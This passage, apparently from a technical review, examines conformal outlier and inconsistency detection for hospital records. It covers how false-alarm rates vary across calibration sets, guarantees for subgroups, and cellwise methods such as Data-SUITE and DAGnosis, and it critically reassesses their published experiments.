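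The spread between hospitals follows a known distribution. For each calibration record, take the share of valid patients who would score higher than it. If the records are independent draws from the same distribution, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The threshold is the kth-highest calibration score, so the realised false-alarm rate is the kth-smallest of n uniform random numbers. That quantity has a Beta distribution:

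$$\text{realised false-alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad k=\lfloor \alpha(n+1)\rfloor$$

Independence matters because exchangeability alone guarantees the average rate but does not make the realised rate settle near it (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2026).

With a 5% target and 1,000 calibration records, the realised false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points and about an 8% chance of exceeding 6%. With 99 records, the standard deviation is 2.2 points, and the rate exceeds 10% about one time in forty. With 19 records, the standard deviation is 4.8 points, nearly as large as the target. The rate then exceeds 10% whenever all 19 records fall outside the highest-scoring tenth of valid patients, which has probability 0.9^19, or about one in seven.

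A stricter target makes the problem worse. Bates and colleagues note that the relative spread of the rate is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so it depends on how many calibration scores lie above the threshold. Cutting the target from 5% to 1% requires five times as many records for the same relative precision. Even with 1,600 records and a 1% target, the realised rate has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

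### Testing many patients against the same records

If a hospital's calibration set happens to contain few high scores, every new patient's p-value will tend to be too small. Because the p-values share this error, they are correlated. Bates and colleagues show that with n calibration records, the correlation is 1/(n + 2) between the p-values of any two patients from the same population as the calibration set. This is only 0.1% with 1,000 records, but it can cause serious error in a test that combines many patients' p-values.

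Combined tests are useful for the kind of change that no single record reveals, such as a shift in the mix of patients. Fisher's test adds up $-2\log p$ over m patients and raises an alarm if the total is too large for m independent p-values. With dependent p-values, the total varies more than the test assumes, with its variance larger by a factor of about 1 + m/n. For large samples, a test at a nominal 5% has a true error rate of

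$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1+m/n}}\right)$$

where $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. If the hospital combines 3,000 patients and has 1,000 calibration records, the true error rate is 20.5%. That is again an average, and for the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets the rate is at least 71.7%. With 100 patients and the same calibration set, it is only 5.8%. Bates and colleagues also derive a corrected version of the test, which shifts and rescales the total.

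Hospitals may also care about what share of their flags are wrong. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flagged inputs that are valid, counting the share as zero if the detector flags none. It can be much higher than the false-alarm rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new patients have a new disease, and the detector catches all of them. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it also flags about 49 of the 980 valid patients, so about 71% of its flags are false.

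The standard way to control this rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the rth p-value is at most αr/m, and flags the first r patients. The procedure can fail when p-values are dependent, but Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values tend to rise and fall together. Under this kind of dependence, the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below α on average over calibration sets.

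The procedure can still miss isolated cases, because a conformal p-value is never smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration records. With 1,000 calibration records, 1,000 new patients and a 10% target, flagging only one patient would require a p-value of at most 0.0001, but the smallest possible is about 0.001. The procedure therefore flags either at least ten patients or none. It could miss a single patient with a new disease even if that patient scored far above every calibration record.

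### More certainty, fewer detections

A hospital that wants assurance about its own calibration set can raise its threshold. The Beta distribution gives the size of the adjustment for a single fixed threshold. To be 90% sure that its false-alarm rate is at most 5%, a hospital with 1,000 calibration records should use the 41st-highest score instead of the 50th, which lowers the average false-alarm rate to 4.1%. With fewer than 45 records, no threshold based on their scores gives that assurance, because even the highest score has more than a 10% chance of producing a false-alarm rate above 5%.

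Bates and colleagues' correction covers all thresholds at once. It finds limits $b_1,\dots,b_n$ such that, when n uniform random numbers are sorted in ascending order, every number is below its limit with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The correction then replaces a p-value of i/(n + 1) with $b_i$. With 1,000 calibration records, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.0377, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. At least 90% of hospitals using the corrected values would keep their realised false-alarm rates within their targets, whichever targets they chose.

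The drawback is that the detector catches fewer outliers, which means it has lower power. Bates and colleagues measured this on seven standard datasets, using a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that also estimates how many inputs are valid. They set the target false discovery rate at 20% and repeated the experiment with many calibration sets. The table shows the false discovery rate that the worst tenth of calibration sets exceeded, followed by the average share of outliers caught.

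| Dataset | False discovery rate, ordinary p-values | False discovery rate, corrected | Outliers caught, ordinary p-values | Outliers caught, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

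The correction removed most detections on Digits and Mammography but almost none on Shuttle, where outliers were easy to spot. Digits and Mammography also had the fewest calibration records, about 1,100 and 1,800, compared with 2,000 for the rest. On the remaining two datasets, the detector caught almost nothing even before the correction. Testing patients in batches can recover some of the lost power. On Digits, the corrected p-values identified 81% of the batches that contained outliers, but a hospital using this method would know only that something was wrong with a batch, not which patients were outliers.

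Even when a false discovery rate is valid for one calibration set, it is an average over future patients. The share of false flags among the patients who actually arrive, the *false discovery proportion*, can be higher. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, give an upper bound on this share that holds at every threshold simultaneously. Valid patients' p-values depend only on how their scores rank among the calibration scores, so a computer can simulate the rankings with uniform random numbers, without data on the patients or the detector. From many simulations, the method finds a curve G(t) that, with 90% probability, stays above the share of valid patients' p-values at or below t, for every t at once. With m new patients, at most mG(t) of the flags at threshold t are then false, and dividing mG(t) by the number of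 flags bounds the false discovery proportion.

The method tightens this bound by estimating how many of the new patients are valid, and by using the fact that lowering the threshold can't add more false flags than total flags. In a simulation with 1,000 calibration records and 1,000 new inputs, of which 10% were outliers, the bound held at all thresholds in 96 of 100 runs, compared with a target of 90.

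This lets a hospital choose its threshold after looking at the results, which the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee does not allow. In an experiment on drug candidates, Song and colleagues imitated an analyst who raised the target share of false selections in steps of 5 percentage points until the procedure selected at least 5% of the candidates. The final target understated the true share, while the new bound stayed above it. But a bound that covers every threshold is loose at any particular one, and it still requires exchangeable data. It also limits only the total number of false flags, so if at most ten of 100 flags are false, all ten could belong to patients under 30.

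### Guarantees for a subgroup

A guarantee on the average false-alarm rate does little to limit the rate in a small subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a share δ of valid patients, an overall rate of 5% only guarantees that the subgroup's rate is at most 5%/δ. For the 2% of patients under 30, that bound is 250%, so the guarantee would still hold if every one of them triggered a false alarm.

More calibration data won't solve this. With a million records, the overall rate would be almost exactly 5%, but the rate for young patients would still be the share of them who score above the common threshold. If their records are sparse and their scores high, their rate could stay at 75% however large the calibration sample.

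One remedy is to compare each patient only with calibration records from the same group. The p-value becomes

$$p_g = \frac{1 + \#\{i \text{ in group } g : S_i \ge S\}}{n_g+1}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of calibration records in the group. Records that are exchangeable overall are also exchangeable within a group, so the earlier ranking argument applies again. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm, for a new patient in the group, is at most α. Scattered groups get a higher threshold as a result, which lets more foreign inputs through.

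The relevant sample size is now $n_g$, which must be at least about 1/α for the detector to flag anyone. With a 5% target, the minimum is 19. The hospital's 1,000 calibration records include 20 from patients under 30, just enough to set a threshold at their highest score. The group's realised false-alarm rate then has about a 12% chance of exceeding 10%. The hospital would need about 50,000 calibration records to get 1,000 from patients under 30. A set of 1,000 records would be expected to contain only about one patient under 30 on dialysis. The p-values for that group could then rarely fall below one-half, and the detector would miss every foreign input that appeared to belong to it.

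Using many small groups also makes it more likely that at least one gets an unlucky threshold. If a hospital has 20 separate groups with 19 calibration records each, all 20 guarantees hold on average, but the chance that at least one group has a realised false-alarm rate above 10% is about 95%.

Calibrating by diagnosis is also complicated by the fact that the new patient's diagnosis is unknown. The detector can compute a p-value for each possible diagnosis, using the calibration patients who have it, and flag the patient if all the p-values are at most 5%. But a diagnosis with fewer than 19 calibration patients can never produce a p-value that low, so a single rare diagnosis could stop the detector from flagging anybody.

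Group thresholds also require someone to name the groups in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a crude way to protect every group that makes up at least a share δ of patients, named or not. They lower the false-alarm target for the whole system from α to αδ. Even if all the false alarms fell on one such group, its false-alarm rate would be at most α. For groups of 2% and a 5% target, the overall target would be 0.1%. The detector would then need at least 999 calibration records to flag anyone, and it would miss many foreign inputs. For prediction intervals, which give a range of likely values instead of a flag, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can do much better without assumptions about the data.

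### Why no guarantee can hold at every input

The strongest guarantee would limit the false-alarm rate for every patient, however unusual. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the equivalent guarantee for prediction intervals is useless when features vary continuously. Any method that provides this guarantee at the 95% level under every possible distribution must give infinitely long intervals at least 95% of the time.

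The same argument works for detectors. For any record x that the hospital would like to flag, we can imagine a second training distribution that is identical to the real one except that one patient in 100 million has record x. Under this second distribution x is valid, so the guarantee allows the detector to flag it at most 5% of the time. But the hospital has only 11,000 training and calibration records, so the chance that x would appear among them is about 0.01%. The detector therefore almost always gets the same data under either distribution and must flag x at almost the same rate, which means at most 5.01% of the time under the real distribution. This limit approaches 5% as the imagined patient becomes rarer.

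Since x could be any record, a detector with this guarantee catches foreign inputs no more often than one that flags 5% of patients at random. A useful guarantee must either cover groups large enough to show up in the sample or rely on the assumption that similar patients have similar scores.

### Comparing a patient with similar patients

Localized p-values use that assumption. Instead of dividing patients into groups, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*, give more weight to calibration records that resemble the new one:

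$$p = \frac{\sum_i H(x_i,\tilde x)\,\mathbf{1}\{S_i \ge S\} + \xi\,H(x,\tilde x)}{\sum_i H(x_i,\tilde x) + H(x,\tilde x)}$$

Here x is the new patient's record, or the part of it used to judge similarity, such as age. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{S_i \ge S\}$ is 1 if the calibration record scores at least as high as the new one, and 0 otherwise. The weight H shrinks with distance from $\tilde x$, a point drawn at random near x, and the bandwidth h sets how fast it shrinks. ξ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the weights were centred on x instead of $\tilde x$, the guarantee would no longer hold exactly on average. Min, Peng and Zou (2026) explain the difference in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*.

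A very large bandwidth gives all records equal weight, which brings back the ordinary p-value. As the bandwidth shrinks, the false-alarm rate within any fixed subgroup approaches the target, but fewer records count. With a bandwidth close to zero, only the new patient's own term remains, and the p-value, though still valid, is just the random number ξ and contains no information about the patient. Min and colleagues separate the error for a particular kind of patient into three parts: error in the learned score, error from having few calibration records, and mismatch between the patient and the records used for comparison. A smaller bandwidth reduces the mismatch but also reduces the effective sample size. For a 24-year-old, a moderate bandwidth can include records from patients in their thirties, which helps only if their scores are distributed similarly.

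Wu and colleagues tested whether local comparison finds outliers that a common threshold misses. In a simulation where the normal spread of the data varied by location, they increased the sample from 800 to 4,000 records. The share of outliers caught with ordinary p-values barely rose, because outliers in places with little normal variation still had unremarkable scores overall. With localized p-values, the share approached 100%. The gains were much smaller on real house sales with artificially altered prices. At a 15% target false discovery rate, with the better of two prediction models, localized p-values caught 87.1% of one type of outlier, compared with 85.8% for ordinary p-values.

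Unequal weights also undermine the proof that Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate. Wu and colleagues restore the guarantee with an extra step that randomly removes some flags. Without such a step, the false discovery rate may exceed its target only slightly. *Almost Controlled* (2026) calculates a case with 32 tests in which weighted p-values give a rate of 11.1% instead of the intended 10%.

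The most direct evidence about a subgroup comes from Wu and colleagues' test on health survey data. The task was to report which of three conditions each person had. An error meant reporting at least one condition the person did not have, and the target error rate was 5%. With 500 labelled records, ordinary p-values met the target overall but not for women with a body mass index above 30. Localized p-values met it both overall and for these women, whose error rates were 3.3% and 3.7% with the two prediction models tested.

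## Checking each feature against the others to find inconsistent records

A single score for a whole record does not show which value is unusual, and one wrong value among dozens may barely change the score. Consistency checks avoid this by testing each feature separately against a prediction made from the others. But testing many features produces more false alarms, and the predictions are least reliable for the kinds of patients the hospital has rarely seen.

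### Predicting one value from the rest

Statisticians call a single deviating value in a table a cellwise outlier. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise Outliers*, give two examples from a dataset of 297 cars. One car's recorded time to reach 60 miles per hour was 0 seconds, an obvious mistake. Another car, a Fiat 500 Abarth, had an ordinary width for a car, but a small one for a car with its top speed and acceleration. Detect Deviating Cells, a method from 2018, flagged the width by predicting it from each of several other features and combining the predictions.

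The same approach could find the clerk's mistake of typing 27 for a patient aged 72. Suppose the hospital's patients have an average age of 65, with a standard deviation of 15 years. A measure of their kidney function averages 70, with a standard deviation of 20, and its correlation with age is −0.8. If both features are Gaussian, a patient with kidney function k has an expected age $\hat{x}$ with variance C:

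$$\hat{x} = 65 - 0.8\cdot\frac{15}{20}\,(k-70), \qquad C = 15^2\,(1-0.8^2) = 81$$

For a kidney function of 60, the expected age is 71 with a standard deviation of 9, so the typed age of 27 is 4.9 standard deviations too low. But the kidney function is also 4.2 standard deviations too low for a 27-year-old. From these two features, the hospital can tell that the values are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong.

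A third feature can help identify which value is wrong. Suppose the stiffness of the patient's arteries is half a standard deviation above average, and stiffness is as strongly correlated with age and kidney function as they are with each other. The age is then 5.5 standard deviations from its predicted value, while the other two features are each 2.6 from theirs. *Cellwise Robust Discriminant Analysis* (2026) describes a procedure that flags the most deviant value first and then predicts the rest without it. With the age removed, kidney function and arterial stiffness agree to within 0.2 standard deviations, so neither is flagged. The procedure would also flag the correct age of a 27-year-old whose kidneys and arteries had aged early.

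### Data-SUITE: intervals from a compressed record

Data-SUITE, the method of Seedat and colleagues, first doubles the training set by adding synthetic records. It samples these from a fitted copula, which models how features depend on one another separately from how each feature is distributed. It then compresses every record using principal component analysis, which replaces the features with fewer weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. Seedat and colleagues used half as many sums as features.

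For each feature i, a decision tree $g_i$ predicts the feature's value from the compressed record $f(x)$. A second model, $\sigma_i$, predicts how large the error is likely to be. On calibration records, Data-SUITE computes the error relative to this expectation:

$$\gamma_i(x)=\frac{|x_i-g_i(f(x))|}{\sigma_i(x)}$$

It finds the value $\epsilon_i$ that about 95% of these scores are at or below, and gives each new record the interval $g_i(f(x)) \pm \epsilon_i\,\sigma_i(x)$. If $\epsilon_i$ is 2 and the predicted age is 70, the interval runs from 60 to 80 when the expected error $\sigma_i(x)$ is 5 years, and from 40 to 100 when it is 15.

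Data-SUITE summarises the d intervals $[l_i, r_i]$ in two measures:

$$\nu(x)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d \mathbf{1}\{x_i\notin[l_i,r_i]\}, \qquad \Delta(x)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d \frac{r_i-l_i}{b_i-a_i}$$

The inconsistency ν is the share of features outside their intervals. The uncertainty Δ is the average width of the intervals, each divided by the feature's full range from $a_i$ to $b_i$. A record can be inconsistent even when its intervals are narrow, for example if age is confidently predicted to be 70 but was typed as 27. If the intervals are so wide that they contain almost any value, a record can be uncertain without being inconsistent.

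By default, Data-SUITE flags a record as inconsistent only if more than half of its features fall outside their intervals. With 14 independent features and a 5% error rate for each, fewer than one in ten million clean records would fail this test. A record with a single wrong value would usually pass too, unless the error also disturbed the predictions for many other features, which can happen because the compressed record includes the feature being checked.

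The intervals have the usual conformal guarantee only if the calibration records are exchangeable with new ones. Data-SUITE's calibration set comes from the enlarged data, so the guarantee also depends on how well the copula imitates real records. In Seedat and colleagues' simulations with three Gaussian features, which are easy to imitate, the intervals contained the true value 95 to 97% of the time, even with noise added to half the test records. Without the compression step, coverage was 87 to 90%.

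They also trained a regression model to predict the third feature from the other two. Its mean squared error was 0.07 on clean data. With noise in half the test records, the error was 0.89 overall, 0.20 on the 100 records with the narrowest intervals and 2.32 on the inconsistent ones. Both measures therefore identified records on which the model did badly, although Data-SUITE had no access to the model.

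### Prostate cancer, incomes and electricity prices

Seedat and colleagues then tested interval width on three real datasets. They trained one classifier to predict deaths among American prostate cancer patients and applied it to British patients. A second predicted whether people in the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, earned over $50,000. A third predicted whether Australian electricity prices would rise or fall, with training data from 1996 and early 1997 and test data from the following period.

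They ranked the test records by uncertainty and compared the classifier's accuracy on the most certain 5% and the most uncertain 5%, then on the top and bottom 10%, and so on up to 100%. The average difference in accuracy was 0.11 for prostate cancer, 0.64 for incomes and 0.26 for electricity, compared with 0.09, 0.56 and 0.15 for the best alternatives.

The result for incomes is suspiciously good. Once each group includes more than half the records, the two overlap, so even a perfect ranking cannot score above about 0.67. To reach 0.64, the classifier must have been right on almost every record with narrow intervals and wrong on almost every record with wide ones, so reversing its predictions for the wide ones would have made it nearly perfect. An ordinary split of census data is unlikely to produce that pattern, so much of the score probably comes from how the data were divided. The prostate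 cancer result is smaller but more realistic.

That test also revealed differences a clinician could use. The distribution of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, looked similar in the two countries overall, but the British patients with wide intervals had higher PSA levels than the most similar American patients. These British patients also had more coexisting illnesses and different treatments.

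The records that Data-SUITE identifies overlapped by only 1 to 18% with those that four outlier detectors flagged, which shows that it measures something different from those detectors. Seedat and colleagues argue that the low overlap also makes the records in-distribution, but this doesn't follow, because two unrelated methods that each flag 10% of records would overlap by about 10% by chance. In the cancer test the records came from another country, and in the electricity test they came from a later period.

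### DAGnosis: a graph chooses the predictors

Huynh and colleagues object that compression mixes relevant and irrelevant features. Their method, DAGnosis, instead learns, for each feature, which others help predict it. It represents these relationships as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows link features that depend directly on each other and never form a loop.

DAGnosis uses the graph to find each feature's *Markov boundary*, the smallest set of other features that makes all the rest irrelevant for predicting it. Formally, feature $X_i$ is independent of the remaining features given its boundary $S_i$, and no proper subset of $S_i$ has this property. The boundary contains the features with arrows into $X_i$, the features that $X_i$ has arrows into, and any other features with arrows into that second group.

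Suppose age affects kidney function, and doctors set the dose of a drug according to kidney function and body weight. The Markov boundary of kidney function then consists of age, dose and weight. Weight alone does not help predict kidney function, but a low dose for a heavy patient suggests that the kidneys are failing. Using the whole boundary instead of only the features with arrows into $X_i$ raised DAGnosis's F1 score from 0.92 to 0.94 in one simulation. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of corrupted records that are flagged.

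DAGnosis builds its intervals by conformalized quantile regression. For each feature, it trains one model to estimate a low percentile from the Markov boundary and another to estimate a high one, using an asymmetric penalty. For the 95th percentile, the penalty for an underestimate is 19 times that for an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the estimate up until only 5% of values exceed it.

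The two estimates, $\hat q_{lo}$ and $\hat q_{hi}$, may be wrong on new data, so DAGnosis checks them on calibration records. Each record's score is

$$E=\max\{\hat q_{lo}-x_i,\; x_i-\hat q_{hi}\}$$

The score is positive if the true value lies outside the estimated range and negative if it lies inside. For an error rate of α, DAGnosis sets $\epsilon_i$ to roughly the (1 − α) quantile of the scores and extends both ends of the range by $\epsilon_i$. If the models estimate kidney function to be between 50 and 80 and $\epsilon_i$ is 4, the final interval is 46 to 84. If the original ranges are too wide, $\epsilon_i$ is negative and the interval shrinks. DAGnosis flags a record if any feature falls outside its interval.

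### Many features, many chances of a false alarm

If a clean record has 14 independent features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one flag is

$$1-0.95^{14}\approx 51\%$$

Hubert and colleagues use the same formula for actual errors. If 5% of the values in a dataset are wrong and the errors occur independently, 97% of records with 70 features contain at least one error. A system that discarded all of those records would keep only 3% of the dataset.

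DAGnosis limits the overall false alarm rate with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the target rate by the number of features. With 20 features and a 10% target, each feature gets an error rate of 0.5%. The chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the 20 separate chances, so it is at most 10% on average, even if the features are related.

The correction requires more calibration data. A 5% alarm threshold requires at least 19 calibration records, and an interval with a 0.5% error rate requires at least 199 to have finite length. Huynh and colleagues set aside about a fifth of their 1,000 training records, which is barely enough. With 200 records, the largest score alone determines the interval, so the actual false-alarm rate for a given feature has about a 13% chance of being more than twice its target. A hospital that measured 60 features and wanted an overall rate of 5% would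 need 1,199 calibration records, more than the 1,000 in the running example.

It also widens the intervals. With Gaussian errors, an interval that covers 95% of values extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the prediction, and one that covers 99.5% extends 2.81. In the age example, the margin grows from 18 years to 25, so an age 20 years too low would no longer trigger a flag.

Flagging a record when any one feature deviates is therefore a very different policy from flagging it only when more than half do. Dong, Sahri and colleagues, who built a data-validation system called DQuag, describe a similar difficulty with automatically generated data-quality rules, which can be so strict that they reject valid records or so loose that they miss errors. Experts often have to adjust these rules as a result.

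### How well the graph works

In their main experiment, Huynh and colleagues generated data from random graphs with 20 features. They corrupted half the test records by changing the rules that produced two of the features. The table gives the F1 scores when the relationships between features were nonlinear.

| Predictors for each feature | 10 arrows | 20 arrows | 30 arrows | 40 arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
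| Markov boundary from a learned graph (DAGnosis) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| All other features | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Compressed record (Data-SUITE) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The advantage was greatest in the sparsest graphs, where most features are irrelevant to one another. In graphs with 40 arrows, the margins of error overlapped. With linear relationships, DAGnosis scored 0.85 to 0.88 and Data-SUITE 0.81 to 0.85. The version that used all the other features included every feature in the Markov boundary, so its lower scores suggest that irrelevant features made the predictions noisier.

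With 10 arrows, DAGnosis caught 95% of the corrupted records and Data-SUITE caught 67%. About nine in ten of each method's flags were correct, but half the records were corrupt. If only 2% were corrupt and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one in six of DAGnosis's flags would be correct.

The gap between the methods also depends on the measure. In a smaller run with 10 arrows, DAGnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 and Data-SUITE had 0.93, a much smaller gap than between their F1 scores.

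DAGnosis outperformed Data-SUITE by a wider margin when the data had more features. With 100 features, its F1 was 0.79, compared with 0.49 for Data-SUITE. With 200 features, the scores were 0.71 and 0.48.

Huynh and colleagues also tested whether the methods could locate an error. They used a chain of four features, each depending on the one before, and corrupted only the last. In the records each method flagged, Data-SUITE flagged an average of 3.48 of the four features and DAGnosis flagged 1.05. Data-SUITE had compressed the four features into two numbers, so an error in one feature changed the predictions for all four. The test was fairly easy for DAGnosis because the last feature in a chain does not affect any others.

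Data-SUITE's three authors also co-wrote DAGnosis, so these comparisons are not independent. The comparisons also used a modified Data-SUITE, with the same type of interval and the same error rate per feature as DAGnosis. This isolates the effect of the predictors but does not test Data-SUITE as originally published.

### Keeping low-income women out of the training data

Huynh and colleagues also used the Adult dataset to test deferral. They split the men evenly between the training and test sets, put women with high incomes in the training set, and gradually added up to 9,000 women with low incomes to the test set. DAGnosis and Data-SUITE each checked the test records, and a classifier predicted income only for people whose records were not flagged.

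With 5,000 low-income women in the test set, DAGnosis flagged more women than Data-SUITE and about the same number of men. The classifier was more accurate on the records DAGnosis left unflagged than on those Data-SUITE left unflagged. Its accuracy on unflagged records was 70.1% with DAGnosis and 68.9% with Isolation Forest, the best of the three outlier detectors that flagged the same number of records.

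This gain is modest, and the design of the test makes it hard to interpret. Every woman in the training set had a high income and every woman in the test set had a low one, so the classifier had learned to associate being a woman with the wrong income level for the test. A rule that deferred every woman, without checking her record for inconsistent values, would have removed all the errors on women.

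It is also doubtful that the missing women were in-distribution. The process that produced the training set could never produce a woman with a low income, so if income counts as part of the record, all the women in the test set were out-of-distribution. Otherwise, it depends on each woman's other features. A woman whose age, education and working hours match those of a high earner is an ordinary input, but the training process would almost never have included a 19-year-old woman in a part-time job.

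This affects the explanation a user sees. For example, DAGnosis flagged a woman because her country of origin was Peru. That feature's Markov boundary contained six others, including occupation. She was a machine operator, and all the female machine operators in the training set came from the United States. The flag was useful because the classifier got her income wrong. But her record contained no error, and the underlying problem was the training set rather than her country of origin. It had few women in her occupation because Huynh and colleagues had removed those with low incomes.

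They repeated the deferral test on credit records from a Taiwanese bank, this time training on women who had defaulted and adding non-defaulting women to the test set. DAGnosis again led to higher accuracy than Data-SUITE. This test has the same weakness, since a woman's sex alone identifies her as part of the missing group.

### Intervals for people the model has seldom seen

The guarantee for a conformal interval, like the one for an alarm threshold, holds only on average over all patients. With 20 features and an allowed error rate of 0.5% for each, a group that makes up 2% of patients could have a false-alarm rate of up to 25% on any one feature without breaking that feature's guarantee. If four features each flagged a different quarter of the group, every member would be flagged. Neither Seedat and colleagues nor Huynh and colleagues reported coverage by subgroup.

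In sparse regions, the intervals can be too wide or too narrow. Suppose the model has learned that kidney function varies greatly among young dialysis patients and gives them an interval from 5 to 120. A mistyped value of 90 would pass, although the check would have caught it in a 70-year-old with an interval from 50 to 80. DAGnosis does not consider an interval's width when flagging records, so the hospital would get no warning that this check could catch almost no errors. Data-SUITE's uncertainty measure would reveal the problem, though averaging over features could weaken the signal.

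Scarce data do not always produce wide intervals, however. DAGnosis's models are collections of decision trees, which give the same prediction to every record in the same branch. If the training data contain too few young dialysis patients to form their own branch, the trees group them with older ones. A young patient then gets an interval whose position and width suit older patients, and may trigger a false alarm. The correction $\epsilon_i$ does not fix this, because it is the same for everyone and mostly reflects common types of patients.

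The guarantee can also fail because of the errors the method is meant to find. Peng, Bao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction with Cellwise Outliers* that a new record with corrupted inputs is no longer exchangeable with the calibration records. If the clerk mistypes the age, every interval that uses the age may be wrong, including those for features the clerk entered correctly. Peng and colleagues studied intervals for a model's output, and their remedy is to detect suspicious input values, replace them with estimates, and process the calibration records in the same way. One version guarantees at least 90% coverage when the nominal level is 95%.

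### Wrong value or unusual patient

The hospital cannot tell from a flag alone whether to correct the record or examine the patient more closely. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) try to separate these cases in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*. In a measurement error, only the recorded value is wrong. In a mechanistic anomaly, the value is correct but an unusual process produced it, so its effects also appear in other features.

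If a clerk mistypes a 72-year-old patient's age as 27, the kidney function, arteries and drug doses all fit a 72-year-old, so one error explains every mismatch. If a patient really is 27 and has kidney disease, the kidney function does not fit the age, but the drug doses fit the kidney function. CALI, the method of Suhr and colleagues, uses a graph of the features to compare such explanations and favours those that need fewer things to have gone wrong.

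CALI checked 5,000 taxi trips in New York. One trip was recorded as 9.4 miles long but lasted 12 seconds, and CALI classified the distance as a measurement error. It classified the fares of two other trips as mechanistic anomalies. Both were exactly $52, the flat fare for Kennedy airport, which does not depend on distance or time. These trips were unusual but valid, so changing their fares would have introduced errors.

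If a feature affects no others, as with the last feature in Huynh and colleagues' chain, no amount of data can separate the two kinds of anomaly. Suhr and colleagues also note that a very unlikely record from the normal process may be misclassified as a mechanistic anomaly. A rare patient's record could therefore get a more detailed explanation that is still wrong.

### When the graph is wrong

DAGnosis's false-alarm guarantee holds even if the graph is wrong, because calibration widens the intervals when predictions are poor. However, a wrong graph makes DAGnosis miss more corrupted records. Huynh and colleagues tested this by randomly adding, removing or reversing arrows in graphs with 100 features and 50 arrows. DAGnosis caught 63% of corrupted records with 10 changes and 55% with 40, while its precision fell only from 85% to 83%. Even with the most damaged graphs, it had a higher F1 score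 than Data-SUITE, at 0.63 compared with 0.49.

Some mistakes in a graph are harmless. Reversing the only arrow between two features leaves each in the other's Markov boundary. But if two arrows point to a feature, reversing one can change which features are in a boundary. In the drug example, weight is in the boundary of kidney function only because both have arrows to the dose.

The random changes may be less harmful than the mistakes a real graph-learning algorithm makes. For the Adult data, Huynh and colleagues used the PC algorithm, which builds a graph from a series of statistical tests of independence. Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2026), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, show that one local error can make arrow directions unreliable in distant parts of the graph. The tests are more likely to err when samples are small.

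Simulated data can also make graphs look easier to learn than they are. In their main experiment, Huynh and colleagues used the NOTEARS algorithm, and the learned graphs worked almost as well as the true ones. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) found that NOTEARS did very well on raw simulated data but far worse once the features were rescaled to equal variance. In typical simulations, variance grows along the arrows, so the algorithm can use it to infer the correct order. In a real protein dataset, the order of the variances matched the arrows little better than chance. Huynh and colleagues generated their data much as these simulations do, so their learned graphs may be better than a hospital could expect from real records.

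Suhr and colleagues tested CALI on measurements from a physical test rig whose true graph is known. The graphs they learned differed substantially from the true one, even on clean data. With the true graph, CALI identified 90% of the features responsible for medium-strength anomalies, but it did worse with a learned graph. For strong anomalies, a method that used no graph did as well as CALI with the true graph and better than CALI with a learned one.

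### A successor without a graph

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *uLEAD-TabPFN*, criticise earlier methods for largely ignoring uncertainty in the relationships between features. Their method transforms each record into a new set of features and predicts each of these from the rest with TabPFN, a model that other researchers trained in advance on large numbers of synthetic tables. It then scores the record by

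$$s(x)=\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^p\frac{(z_j-\hat\mu_j)^2}{\hat\sigma_j^2}$$

where $z_j$ is the jth of the p new features, $\hat\mu_j$ its predicted value and $\hat\sigma_j^2$ the expected variance. A small deviation counts heavily where values are normally predictable, and a large one counts little where they vary widely. This reduces false alarms in variable groups, but it hides errors in the same way that wide intervals do.

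Lu and colleagues tested each part of the method on datasets with up to 100 features. The full version had an average AUROC of 0.832. Removing the variance term lowered it to 0.813, and replacing TabPFN with a decision tree lowered it to 0.785. Predicting the original features instead of the transformed ones lowered it the most, to 0.720.

This seems to contradict Huynh and colleagues' argument for working with the original features. But on these datasets, the transformation produced as many features as it replaced, whereas Data-SUITE kept only half. The transformation could therefore make the features easier to predict from one another without discarding information. In a dataset for spotting diseased trees, the other features could explain 65% of a feature's variance on average before the transformation and 99% after it.

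On the tree data, the method reached an AUROC of 0.975, while most alternatives scored below 0.75. But its average over all 57 datasets in the comparison was 0.808, almost the same as the 0.809 of a simple nearest-neighbour detector. It ranked first on datasets with more than 20 features and seventh on those with 20 or fewer.

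## How detectors are evaluated and what pooled scores hide

Researchers usually test a detector with two datasets. They train a model on one, such as CIFAR-10, and treat its held-out images as valid. They treat images from the other, such as photographs of house numbers, as foreign. The detector scores both sets of images, and the researchers measure how well the scores separate them. Every image counts equally, so a group with few images hardly affects the result.

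### Two meanings of "false positive"

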